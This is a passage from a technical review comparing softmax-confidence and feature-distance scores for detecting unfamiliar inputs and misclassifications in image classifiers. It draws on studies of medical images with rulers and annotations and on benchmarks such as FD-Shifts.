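MSP has the opposite weakness, since it can stay high on inputs unlike anything in the training data. For example, multiplying the whole feature vector of an ape with $h_1 = 2$ by ten raises the log-odds from 8 to 80. The classifier becomes more confident, even though the input is now extremely far from every ape in the training data.

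*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common kind of network can assign high confidence to inputs far from its training data. A ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and the usual linear layers therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

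If an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the logits are

$$l(\alpha x) = \alpha Vx + a$$

where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ are fixed. The gaps between the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax pushes the probability of the leading class towards 100%. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two rows of $V$ are identical. Dividing the logits by a constant to soften the probabilities only delays the effect.

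Some classifiers do not become arbitrarily confident far from the training data. Hein and colleagues showed that radial basis function networks, which base their outputs on closeness to stored points, approach equal probabilities for all classes there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding a suitably designed extra class also prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes, because the extra class comes to dominate them as the input moves away from the data.

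The theorem may not matter much for images. Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be multiplied by ever larger numbers, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not directly apply to images. Pearce and colleagues go further and argue that the theorem is misleading about deep networks. These networks learn to respond to the patterns that distinguish their classes. An unfamiliar image usually lacks those patterns or combines them in odd ways, which tends to make the features smaller, the logits closer together and the confidence lower.

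Their measurements partly support this. They trained networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. MSP had an average AUROC-OOD of 88%, far above the 50% in the 512-feature example, and a density score had 93%. But unfamiliar datasets are only one kind of shift, and Anthony and Kamnitsas found that artefacts in medical images can raise softmax confidence.

Even when inputs are not extreme, uncertainty about the label is a poor guide to unfamiliarity. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues looked at ImageNet photographs that show objects from more than one class. These images are familiar, but confidence is low because several labels may be reasonable. Confidence-based scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC-OOD of only about 60%.

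The opposite mistake was also common. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the confidence-based scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 networks. These scores could not distinguish pictures of striped textures from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

These two mistakes are not equally serious for failure detection. Low confidence in a photograph with several plausible labels is useful, since the network's answer is more likely to be marked wrong. Xia and Bouganis make a similar point about new classes, arguing that a system that should reject both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs does not need to tell them apart. High confidence in a striped texture, which belongs to a new class, is harmful for both tasks.

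### Distance can miss unfamiliar inputs as well

Distance seems to be a bad test of error, and Li and colleagues argue that it is a flawed test of unfamiliarity too. They identify two separate causes.

The network may not have learned the features that would reveal an unfamiliar input. In one experiment, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy. Telling cats from vehicles does not require knowing what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The feature vectors for pictures of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC-OOD of 53.7%. Every prediction on the dogs was wrong, so the distance failed to identify these errors as well as the unfamiliar inputs. Ren and colleagues had already observed that the Mahalanobis distance works very well on inputs that differ greatly from the training data but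 often fails on similar ones.

To measure how much of the problem comes from missing features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar feature vectors. Ordinary detectors don't have labelled unfamiliar examples, so the oracle is a demanding standard. The study used four networks trained on ImageNet and three unfamiliar datasets, and on the harder datasets even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any feature-based detector, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one cannot. Larger networks with more training data reduced this error slowly, and the largest one tested still had an irreducible error of over 5% on a difficult set of new classes. They argue that adding a confidence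 score cannot supply the missing information because the logits come from the same features.

The other cause is irrelevant features, which obscure a difference that the network has learned. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the principal components that worked best for each unfamiliar dataset. This raised its AUROC-OOD by more than 10 percentage points on average and, in the vision transformers, a type of image network, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. The gain is an upper limit on what a designer could expect, because Li and colleagues chose the components using the unfamiliar images.

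This result suggests that an earlier estimate by Pearce and colleagues may overstate how much the features of unfamiliar and familiar inputs overlap. They compared average AUROC-OOD scores and attributed 4.2 percentage points of the shortfall to softmax, either because it was too confident far from the data or because ambiguous familiar inputs also scored low. They attributed another 7.4 points to unfamiliar inputs whose feature vectors overlapped with familiar ones. But those 7.4 points are their density score's entire shortfall from a perfect AUROC, so attributing them all to overlap assumes that the score used the features almost perfectly. If irrelevant features hurt that score about as much as they hurt the Mahalanobis distance, overlap accounts for fewer than 7.4 points.

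Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, explains why a detector cannot find the relevant directions by itself. Suppose unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones by a constant shift in feature space. If the detector fits a single Gaussian to the familiar data, its AUROC-OOD depends only on the size of the shift relative to the familiar data's spread, not on its direction. A classifier trained on both groups can learn that direction and concentrate on it.

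Balachandran compared the two approaches in 19 settings with images, text and scanned documents. The classifier with labelled examples reached an AUROC-OOD of 87% to 100%. The best detector without labelled examples was almost as good on very different inputs and usually 2 to 10 points behind on similar ones. The largest gap was 88% against 60%, when a text classifier had to recognise posts from an unfamiliar newsgroup about Mac hardware.

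Li and colleagues found that the useful directions differ from one unfamiliar dataset to another. Kamoi and Kobayashi detected house numbers best in the directions where the training data vary least. Balachandran found that most of the difference lay in the directions where the data vary most. Directions where the data barely vary held at most 0.5% of the difference, but the Mahalanobis distance placed 9% to 27% of its weight on them.

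## A controlled test on skin and breast images

A ruler next to a mole makes a photograph unfamiliar to a classifier that has never seen a ruler, but it doesn't change what the mole is. If an image's distance from the training data depends mostly on features that have little to do with the label, that distance should be good at detecting the ruler but poor at predicting whether the classifier's diagnosis is right. In 2024, Anthony and Kamnitsas tested this on two sets of medical images, measuring AUROC-OOD and AUROC-f for 16 scores.

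### Images with artefacts, and copies without them

The skin photographs come from the D7P dataset. The classifier had to decide whether each one showed a nevus (an ordinary mole) or something else. The breast images are ultrasound scans from the BreastMNIST dataset, with the classes normal, benign and malignant. Some photographs contain a grid ruler and some scans contain annotations, neither of which is clinically useful for diagnosis.

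Anthony and Kamnitsas sorted the images by hand into those with such an artefact and those without. They trained classifiers on 90% of the images without artefacts and kept the other 10% as familiar test images. The images with artefacts served as the unfamiliar test images, a case of covariate shift.

| | Skin | Breast |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | Grid ruler | Annotations |
| Images without the artefact | 1,403 | 552 |
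| Familiar test images (10% of these) | about 140 | about 55 |
| Unfamiliar test images, with the artefact | 250 | 228 |

On each dataset they trained two standard image networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, five times each with different random seeds.

They also made an artefact-free copy of each of the 478 unfamiliar images by marking the artefact's pixels, replacing them with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothing the edges of the patch. They avoided using a generative model because it might add a new artefact or change the true diagnosis. If the classifier labels the original and the copy differently, the artefact has presumably affected its prediction.

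The skin images allow a cleaner comparison because nevi make up 59% of the photographs with rulers and 59% of those without. Among the breast images, normal scans make up 23% of those without annotations but only 3% of those with them, perhaps because a normal scan has no lesion to mark. Some of a detector's success on the breast scans could therefore come from this difference in diagnoses rather than from the annotations.

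### What the 16 scores achieved

Twelve of the scores were confidence-based and four were feature-based. The table shows results for two of each, as percentages averaged over the five seeds. DICE is a confidence-based score that ignores the output layer's less important weights.

| Data and network | Score | AUROC-OOD | AUROC-f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | MSP | 49.3 | 64.0 |
| | DICE | 68.5 | 67.8 |
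| | Mahalanobis | 76.9 | 62.1 |
| | Multi-branch Mahalanobis | 80.7 | 61.7 |
| Skin, VGG16 | MSP | 51.9 | 62.0 |
| | DICE | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| | Mahalanobis | 72.5 | 57.8 |
| | Multi-branch Mahalanobis | 73.8 | 56.8 |
| Breast, ResNet18 | MSP | 55.8 | 66.3 |
| | DICE | 58.0 | 70.9 |
| | Mahalanobis | 77.1 | 52.7 |
| | Multi-branch Mahalanobis | 77.4 | 53.9 |
| Breast, VGG16 | MSP | 52.4 | 62.4 |
| | DICE | 59.1 | 64.0 |
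| | Mahalanobis | 72.5 | 52.2 |
| | Multi-branch Mahalanobis | 76.8 | 52.0 |

Mahalanobis beat MSP at detecting unfamiliar images by 20 to 28 points in all four settings, but MSP was better at failure detection in all four. On skin images, MSP led at failure detection by 2 points with ResNet18 and 4 with VGG16. On breast scans, it led by 14 points with ResNet18 and 10 with VGG16, and Mahalanobis was barely better than guessing at this task.

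The small gap on skin could easily be chance. Anthony and Kamnitsas report the averages without error bars. As a rough estimate, if the classifiers are right about three-quarters of the time, the limited number of test images alone gives each AUROC-f a standard error of about 3 points on skin and 4 on breast. Averaging over five seeds doesn't reduce this error much, because all five networks are tested on the same artefact images. The breast result is more convincing, although the two networks use the same scans, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

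MSP wasn't good at finding errors either. Its AUROC-f was 62% to 66%, which means it ranked the wrong prediction above the correct one in at least a third of pairs. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 93% for MSP on CIFAR-10.

Annotations appear on 81% of the breast test images. If the classifier is about equally accurate with and without them, only about 4% of the pairs used to calculate AUROC-f consist of two familiar scans, meaning scans without annotations. Anthony and Kamnitsas conclude that feature-based scores are worse at finding errors on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but the AUROC-f values on breast scans are almost entirely evidence about unfamiliar data.

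All four feature-based scores had a lower AUROC-f than MSP in every setting. They detected artefacts less consistently. Gram matrices reached only 53.6% on skin images with ResNet18, and relative Mahalanobis reached 52.7% on breast scans with VGG16, almost the same as MSP.

Many of the 12 confidence-based scores are nearly equivalent, so testing them all adds less evidence than testing 12 independent scores would. On skin images with ResNet18, the nine that needed no tuning all had an AUROC-f between 63.6% and 64.2%. With only two classes, MSP and entropy both depend only on the gap between the two logits, so in principle they rank images identically.

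The other three were DICE, ODIN (which softens the probabilities and shifts the pixels slightly) and ReAct (which caps unusually large features). Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned these on OOD data and present the results as upper bounds. On skin with ResNet18, ODIN had an AUROC-OOD of 64.6%, 15 points above MSP, but its AUROC-f was 5 points below MSP's. ReAct showed the same pattern. So even a score that uses the output layer can get worse at finding errors as it gets better at detecting unfamiliar images, as Xia and Bouganis had found with the energy score. DICE did better than MSP at both tasks with ResNet18, but with VGG16 on skin it was somewhat worse than MSP at finding errors.

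GradNorm, one of the 12 confidence-based scores tested, had about the same AUROC-f as MSP on skin images. On breast scans, its AUROC-f fell to about 54% with both networks, close to that of Mahalanobis, so a score that uses the output layer can still be nearly useless for finding errors. The size of the feature vector, one of GradNorm's two factors, may cause this poor ranking.

### An early layer, chosen to find artefacts

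Anthony and Kamnitsas computed the Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis scores after "module 5", one of the first of more than 50 operations in ResNet18. For multi-branch Mahalanobis, they used only the first branch. They chose early layers because these had seemed best for detecting simple artefacts in their chest X-ray experiments.

Using an early layer favours OOD detection over failure detection, because that layer reflects little of the computation that produces the diagnosis. Some of the weakness at failure detection may therefore come from the choice of layer rather than from using distance.

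The results for relative Mahalanobis support the same conclusion. In the 512-feature example, it was nearly as good as MSP at finding errors, but on the medical images its AUROC-f was only 50.5% to 57.1%, lower than that of the ordinary score in all four settings. This may be because the classes barely differ in an early layer. The distance to the nearest class and the distance to the whole training set would then be almost the same, so subtracting one from the other would leave very little signal.

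A fairer test of distance would use later layers, where the classes are further apart. Anthony and Kamnitsas write that they saw the same weakness at failure detection in every layer they used, but left out those results for lack of space. Without the numbers, it is hard to tell whether a later layer comes close to MSP or does as poorly as module 5. A later layer might also be much worse at detecting the ruler, which would force the designer to choose between detecting rulers and detecting failures.

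### Right for the wrong reason

Confidence-based scores can detect an artefact only if it makes the classifier less sure. Anthony and Kamnitsas used the edited copies to compare VGG16's output for skin photographs with and without the ruler, and showed that artefacts often don't have this effect. Adding the ruler changed a wrong diagnosis to a correct one in one example and did the reverse in another. Predictions on images with the ruler could be as confident as those on familiar images.

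They also made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a network's output back through its layers to estimate how much each pixel contributed. From these, they suggest that a classifier learns to associate certain patterns of light and dark with a diagnosis, and that an artefact unrelated to the disease can raise confidence in that diagnosis if it resembles one of these patterns.

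They also suggest a theorem by Hein and colleagues about ReLU networks as an explanation, but it does not directly apply to images.

MSP's AUROC-OOD of 49.3% is consistent with rulers raising confidence on some images, but doesn't prove that they do. MSP would also score about 50% if rulers had no effect on the classifier's output. The changed diagnoses are better evidence because they show that rulers affect the output at least sometimes.

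AUROC-f counts a prediction as correct even if it is right only because of an artefact, which can inflate the score. Suppose a classifier is right on 70 ruler images and wrong on 30, and 10 of the 70 are right only because of the ruler. If each of the other 60 has a higher MSP than 60% of the wrong predictions, MSP's AUROC-f on those 60 is 60%. The ruler might also make the classifier unusually confident, so that each of the remaining 10 has a higher MSP than 90% of the wrong predictions. Including these 10 raises AUROC-f to 64%, although MSP is no better at recognising sound diagnoses.

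These predictions are arguably successes, because the diagnosis is right whatever produced it, and a gate that withheld it would withhold a correct answer. But Anthony and Kamnitsas define a trustworthy prediction as one that is both likely to be accurate and unlikely to depend on unfamiliar features. They worry that high accuracy on images with artefacts gives people too much confidence in the classifier, whose performance could collapse if the relationship between artefacts and diagnoses changed. For example, a classifier that takes a ruler as a sign of a nevus will do well in a clinic that mostly photographs nevi with rulers, but badly in one that uses rulers only for suspicious lesions.

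When a label changes, the artefact may not be responsible. If an image is close to the boundary between two classes, almost any edit might change its label, including an imperfect patch. A useful control would have been to paste similar patches into images without artefacts and count how often the label changed. Anthony and Kamnitsas do not describe such a control, but their filtering experiment gives some indirect evidence.

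### Filtering with one score, then with both

Anthony and Kamnitsas used MSP and the Mahalanobis score to filter VGG16's predictions. They tried each score alone and then both in sequence, first removing predictions with a low Mahalanobis score and then those with a low MSP.

| Gate | Accuracy of accepted predictions | Share of unfamiliar images among them |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Higher than with no gate | Much the same |
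| Mahalanobis | In some cases lower than with no gate | Lower |
| Mahalanobis, then MSP | Higher | Lower |

Their description of the threshold is ambiguous. They set it at the 75th percentile of the scores of the held-out familiar images and removed every prediction below it. Taken literally, this accepts only the top 25% of familiar images. But researchers in this field often describe a threshold by the share of familiar images it accepts, so it seems more likely that they meant a threshold that accepts 75%. If the two scores are roughly independent, two gates that each accept 25% would leave about 3 of the 55 familiar breast scans, far too few to measure accuracy. Gates that each accept 75% would leave about 31.

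**MSP alone** made the accepted predictions more accurate but did little to reduce the share of images with artefacts. This is expected with an AUROC-OOD of about 52%, because a score that can barely distinguish images with artefacts from those without rejects a similar share of each.

Among the accepted predictions on unfamiliar images, the proportion that were right only because of the artefact went up. This is the indirect evidence that the artefacts are responsible for the changed labels. If those labels had changed merely because the images were close to a decision boundary, the predictions would have had low MSP, and the gate would have removed disproportionately many of them. Their share rose instead, so many of them must have been confident.

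Mahalanobis alone removed more of the images with artefacts, but the remaining predictions were sometimes less accurate than the full set, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. This drop in accuracy may seem odd, because Mahalanobis had an AUROC-f above 50% with VGG16 on both datasets (57.8% on skin and 52.2% on breast), so it should have been slightly better than a random gate.

One possible explanation is that AUROC-f combines the two kinds of image. Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of the 140 familiar skin images and 70% of the 250 with rulers. A detector that separated the two groups perfectly but ranked images at random within each would have an AUROC-f of 56%, because the familiar images score higher and are more often right. Filtering with it would not improve accuracy within either group. Chance may also play a part. If the gate accepts 41 of the 55 familiar breast scans,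 a single prediction changes accuracy by more than 2 percentage points.

**Using both gates** made the accepted predictions more accurate, and artefacts had influenced fewer of them. It also rejected the most predictions. If each gate accepts 75% of familiar images, the two together reject between 25% and 50% of them, depending on how much their rejections overlap. Anthony and Kamnitsas argue that the greater reliability justifies the extra rejections and recommend that systems include a score of each kind.

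The experiment supports using the Mahalanobis score to remove images with artefacts, which MSP could not do. It is weaker evidence that combining the two scores finds errors better than MSP alone. Two gates reject more predictions than one, but a stricter MSP threshold would also have rejected more and might have raised accuracy just as much. A fair test would compare the two gates with an MSP gate that accepts the same number of predictions. Anthony and Kamnitsas believed they were the first to demonstrate the benefit of combining the two families, although Xia and Bouganis had added feature-based scores to softmax confidence two years earlier.

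### Later work from the same group

Anthony and Kamnitsas have since co-written *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025), which aims to improve the detection of unfamiliar medical images. It trains a new network for each incoming image, solely to tell that image apart from the training images. Unusual images take fewer training rounds to separate, so the number of rounds serves as the score. The hospital and the developer exchange only the network's parameters, so neither has to share its images.

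DIsoN compares the new image only with training images of the predicted class. This could conceivably help find errors, since a malignant scan that the classifier labelled benign would be easier to separate from the benign scans than a truly benign one. But a ruler in the image would also make it easy to separate, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. Wagner and colleagues report that DIsoN outperformed existing detectors on 12 tasks, including some with skin and breast images, but these tests measured OOD detection and do not show how well it finds errors.

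Anthony and colleagues returned to skin images in 2026 with a much larger dataset, ISIC. They trained classifiers on about 25,000 photographs to tell malignant from benign lesions and used colour charts and ink marks as the artefacts. On colour charts, Mahalanobis had an AUROC-OOD of 95% or more, while MSP had less than 60%. But on ink in colours unlike those of a lesion, such as purple and black, Mahalanobis had 64% and MSP had about 69%. The advantage of feature-based scores at detecting artefacts therefore depends on the artefact, even when the images are of the same kind.

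Most methods found artefacts easier to detect when their colour resembled the lesion's, although one would expect the opposite. For ink and colour charts together, changing from lesion-like colours to other colours lowered AUROC-OOD by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based methods and 1.5 for confidence-based ones. Anthony and colleagues call this the "Invisible Gorilla Effect", after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Their explanation is that colour differences lie mostly in directions where the training features vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight.

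Only 22 of the ink images had red ink and no other colour, so the comparison between ink colours is weak evidence by itself. The researchers therefore also recoloured the charts digitally, leaving the rest of each photograph unchanged. Most methods again did worse on colours unlike those of a lesion.

A chest X-ray experiment gives more direct evidence that the effect depends on which image features the classifier has learned to use. The heart appears bright in ordinary X-rays, and the Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. When Anthony and colleagues trained new classifiers on X-rays with darkened hearts, the dark squares became easier to detect.

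In the supplement, Anthony and colleagues also report the Mahalanobis score's AUROC-OOD for ink throughout ResNet18. It varied greatly between layers, and at some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. Results from a single layer, such as module 5 in the 2024 experiment, may therefore not hold for other layers.

The 2026 study compares how much each ink colour reduced the classifier's accuracy with how well Mahalanobis detected it, though it does not measure how well the scores rank individual errors. If distance tracked error, the most harmful colours should have been the easiest to detect. The correlation was weak, at 0.39, but four colours are too few to be conclusive. The result for purple ink is more informative, because purple lowered accuracy by 20 points yet was one of the harder colours to detect with Mahalanobis.

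## What larger benchmarks found on familiar and shifted data

The skin and breast experiment had small test sets and measured distance in an early layer, so it can't show how feature-based scores compare with MSP in general. Larger benchmarks cover more datasets, networks and kinds of shift. In nearly all of them, MSP does better than feature-based scores on familiar data, but the result on unfamiliar data depends largely on whether the classifier can still be right.

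### Errors on familiar photographs

Xia and Bouganis trained classifiers on a 200-class subset of ImageNet that Kim and colleagues had assembled, with 10,000 test images. They trained five copies and averaged the results. Their ResNet-50 misclassified 19% of the test images. The unfamiliar images came from nine collections that contain none of the 200 classes, ranging from closely related ImageNet classes to colonoscopy frames and random noise.

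They measured how well each score separated correctly classified familiar images from misclassified familiar images (AUROC-f on familiar data) and from unfamiliar images. The second measure is close to AUROC-OOD but leaves out misclassified familiar images.

| Score (ResNet-50) | Correct against misclassified familiar images | Correct familiar against unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 | 91.0 |
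| Energy | 82.1 | 92.1 |
| ViM | 80.6 | 92.3 |
| GradNorm | 60.2 | 85.2 |
| Size of the feature vector | 48.1 | 78.2 |
| Residual | 47.6 | 58.5 |

The size of the feature vector shows the difference between the two tasks most clearly. It was fairly good at detecting unfamiliar images but no better than chance at detecting errors. The residual did equally badly on errors, but it is a weaker example because it was also poor at detecting unfamiliar images, scoring below 50% on four of the nine collections. With this many test images, sampling error in the AUROC-f values should be less than one percentage point.

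The differences look larger at a practical threshold. A gate that accepts 95% of correct predictions also accepts 52% of the errors on familiar data if it uses MSP, 70% if it uses energy and 78% if it uses ViM. If it uses the size of the feature vector as its score, it accepts 95% of the errors, as a random gate would.

The breast scans suggested that one of GradNorm's two factors, the size of the feature vector, may worsen its ranking of errors. GradNorm's 60% supports this. On a second network, DenseNet-121, size alone had an AUROC-f of 37%, so misclassified images tended to have *larger* feature vectors than correctly classified ones. GradNorm fell to 50% on that network.

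ViM beat MSP by an average of 1.3 points on unfamiliar images, but most of that lead came from random noise. Without the noise images, the lead shrinks to 0.2 points. ViM beat MSP on only four of the nine collections.

Even with them, ViM's lead on unfamiliar images is too small to make up for the errors it misses. ViM is 9.8 points worse than MSP at detecting misclassified familiar images and 1.3 points better at detecting unfamiliar ones. In a system that should reject both, ViM would have the better overall AUROC only if unfamiliar images outnumbered misclassified familiar ones by more than 7 to 1. For a network that misclassifies 19% of familiar images, that means about 1.4 unfamiliar images for every familiar one, a mixture few systems would face.

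Energy lost 8 points on familiar errors although it is computed directly from the logits. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, found the same thing in video. They trained classifiers to recognise human actions from video combined with optical flow, which records how things move between frames. On the Kinetics-600 dataset, MSP had an AUROC-f of 87%, compared with 81% for the largest logit and 80% for energy. MSP also led on two smaller datasets, and on a fourth the three scores were within half a point of each other. They tested no feature-based scores, so their results don't show how well distance-based scores would do.

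### Errors on familiar medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine scores on six medical datasets. The images ranged from 28-pixel-wide pictures of kidney cells to large photographs of the retina. Most of the nine scores were variants of softmax confidence, some of which average the predictions of several networks. Three relied on features:

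- the Trust Score, a ratio of two distances
- ConfidNet, a second network that reads the classifier's features and predicts the probability it gives to the true label
- DUQ, which replaces softmax with the distance to the centre of each class

None of the alternatives consistently beat MSP. The scores that needed no separate training also failed to beat it consistently on two other network designs. MSP's AUROC-f was above 75% on every dataset, but on most of them a threshold that accepted 80% of correct predictions also accepted a large share of the incorrect ones.

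The Trust Score's results are the most informative because it compares two distances, and a comparison of this kind ranked errors almost perfectly in the 512-feature example. It did well on four of the six datasets, including the breast ultrasound scans from which BreastMNIST comes, where the Mahalanobis distance had barely beaten guessing. (Bernhardt and colleagues split the scans at random, so annotations were not a sign of unfamiliarity in their test.) But the Trust Score was much worse than MSP on kidney cells and on chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia.

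Bernhardt and colleagues mapped the features in two dimensions and found that the classes overlapped more on those two datasets. This is a sensible explanation, because when images of different classes lie close together, the nearest image of another class is about as close as the nearest image of the predicted class, whether or not the prediction is right. But the evidence comes from two datasets and a mapping method that distorts distances.

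DUQ is harder to judge because it classified only 56% of the breast scans correctly, compared with 74% for the ordinary network, so it had a different and much larger set of errors to detect. One of the six datasets is also not strictly familiar, since its training and test images of colon tissue come from different clinical centres.

### Shifts that keep the same classes

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to test failure detection on familiar data and under several kinds of shift. It uses six image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife camera photographs, slides of lymph-node tissue, and ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad categories.

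The benchmark includes new classes, but two of its shifts keep the true label among the classifier's classes. In tests on unseen subclasses, the classifier learns a broad class from some of its subclasses and then has to classify images from the others. With CIFAR-100, for example, it learns "fish" from four kinds of fish and is tested on a fifth. The corruption tests use 15 kinds of image damage, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths.

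Jaeger and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance from the features of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on each dataset. The table compares the distance with MSP on CIFAR-100. AURC is in thousandths, so 14.2 means an average error rate of 1.42% among accepted predictions.

| Test data | Accuracy (%) | AURC, MSP | AURC, Mahalanobis | AUROC-f, MSP | AUROC-f, Mahalanobis |
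|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 91.6 | 14.2 | 21.4 | 90.3 | 83.0 |
| Unseen subclasses | 79.9 | 70.0 | 158 | 81.8 | 57.6 |
| Corruptions | 77.0 | 69.0 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 81.8 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 45.2 | 238 | 219 | 91.9 | 94.3 |

Accuracy was the same for both scores, so the differences within each row come from the ranking alone. Comparing rows is riskier because the classifier for unseen subclasses learned broad classes, while the others learned all 100 narrow ones.

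MSP was better in the first three rows, and by far the largest gap was on unseen subclasses. Without a gate, the classifier was wrong on 20% of those images. Averaged over all coverage levels, gating with MSP reduced the error rate to 7%, and gating with Mahalanobis reduced it only to 16%. A new kind of fish, like the unseen ape, is unfamiliar but usually gets the right label.

The distance did better on corrupted images, where it came within 6 points of MSP on AUROC-f. A plausible reason is that damage such as heavy blur both moves an image away from the training data and destroys the evidence for its label, which makes a large distance and a wrong prediction more likely to occur together.

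MSP had the lower AURC in all 12 FD-Shifts tests without new classes: six on familiar data, four on unseen subclasses and two on corruptions.

Mahalanobis was still useful, with an AUROC-f on familiar data ranging from 68% on wildlife photographs to 90% on CIFAR-10, compared with 52% to 62% on the skin and breast images. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one cause, but a large pretrained network probably keeps the classes further apart than an early layer of a small network does. An ambiguous image is then more likely to fall between the classes, at some distance from all of them. So distance can be fairly informative about errors if the features are good, although MSP is more so.

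This comparison also depends on numerical precision. When a network is very confident, the computer may round the softmax probability to exactly 1, and MSP can no longer rank the images that share that value. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC-f of 86% for MSP using standard 32-bit numbers and 95% using 64-bit numbers. Mahalanobis had 90%, so at 32-bit precision it would have looked like the better detector of errors on this dataset, purely because of rounding. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers throughout their benchmark. They found only marginal effects on the convolutional networks, which were less confident.

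### Accuracy in a new domain

Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) reached a conclusion more favourable to features in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*. They tested nine scores with nine classifiers on 32 tasks from six datasets, 2,592 combinations in all. Each task leaves one domain out of training. For example, a classifier learns from photographs, paintings and sketches, then has to recognise the same classes in cartoons.

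They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, applied it to the new domain, and recorded how much more accurate the accepted predictions were than the full set. In one cartoon example, the classifier was right on all nine images closest to the training data and on only two of the nine furthest away. The table gives median results, with accuracy gains in percentage points and coverage in per cent.

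| Dataset | Nearest neighbours: gain (coverage) | MSP: gain (coverage) | Mahalanobis: gain (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 11 (66) | 7 (84) | 1 (80) |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 8 (82) | 8 (84) | 1 (91) |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 2 (87) | 2 (93) | 0 (93) |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras in new places) | 32 (37) | 4 (85) | 5 (62) |
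| DomainNet (six visual styles) | 4 (85) | 3 (94) | −1 (92) |
| SVIRO (car interiors) | 4 (28) | 4 (60) | 2 (20) |

One notable result came from TerraIncognita, where accuracy fell steeply when the cameras moved to a new place. MSP still accepted 85% of the images, and the predictions it accepted were 38 points less accurate than the classifier's predictions on familiar data. The nearest-neighbour score accepted only 37%, and those predictions were 8 points less accurate than on familiar data. A designer who had to choose a threshold without images from the new place would have been much safer with the nearest-neighbour score.

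However, the two scores rejected very different numbers of images, so the gains don't show which one ranked the images better. If a shift lowers every score by the same amount, the gate accepts fewer images, but their order and the AUROC-f within the new domain stay the same. Müller and colleagues also compared accuracy at equal coverage on PACS and TerraIncognita. In that comparison, ViM performed about as well as the largest logit, a confidence-based score, although it had gained 28 points on TerraIncognita at the fixed threshold. The comparison did not include nearest neighbours, but it suggests that much of the apparent advantage comes from where the threshold falls.

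This strictness had a drawback on SVIRO, where nearest neighbours and MSP both gained 4 points, but nearest neighbours accepted less than half as many images as MSP.

Results also depend on which feature-based score is used. Müller and colleagues describe feature-based scores as competitive with those that use logits, but they include only nearest neighbours and ViM in that group. They class the Mahalanobis distance as "density-based", and it was nearly useless on most of the datasets. On DomainNet, the predictions it accepted were slightly *less* accurate than the full set. Among purely feature-based scores, the evidence therefore supports nearest neighbours and counts against the Mahalanobis distance.

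### New classes reverse the ranking

Mahalanobis overtakes MSP in the last row of the CIFAR-100 table, where the classifier is tested on CIFAR-10 images from classes it wasn't trained on. Across FD-Shifts, Mahalanobis had the lower (better) AURC in 8 of 11 tests with new classes, but the higher AURC in all 12 tests without them.

The main reason is that every prediction on a new class is wrong, and Jaeger and colleagues leave errors on familiar images out of these tests. AUROC-f in this row therefore measures almost the same thing as AUROC-OOD.

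The accuracy is 45.2% because the test combines the familiar images that the classifier got right, about 8,240 of 9,000, with 10,000 images from new classes that it can't get right. The test leaves out the familiar images it got wrong. Even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 189 on this mixture, so the scores of 219 and 238 are better than they look.

Excluding familiar errors does little to explain the reversal, because there were only about 760 of them. Including them and combining the AUROC-f values in proportion gives about 92% for MSP and 94% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis would still lead because the test contains 13 new-class images for every familiar error.

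Mahalanobis is 2.4 points better than MSP at detecting new classes but 7.3 points worse at detecting errors on familiar classes, so the two scores perform equally well overall when there are about three new-class images for each of those errors. For this classifier, that happens when about a fifth of all inputs belong to new classes. Below that share, MSP detects errors better overall.

Müller and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added images of unknown classes to the test sets of 16 of their domains, up to a quarter of each set. As that share grew, the accuracy gain from ViM rose significantly faster than the gains from the other scores. Nearest neighbours showed the same trend, but their results varied too much for it to be statistically significant.

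Mahalanobis does not always recognise new classes better than MSP, either. When Jaeger and colleagues held back 40% of the animal classes in the wildlife photographs, Mahalanobis had an AUROC-f of 71% on the new classes, compared with 86% for MSP. They suspect that features learned from ImageNet fit these photographs badly, since the transformer was also less accurate on them than a convolutional network. In the other two comparisons where Mahalanobis did worse, both on house numbers, the gap was small.

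### The best score changes with the network

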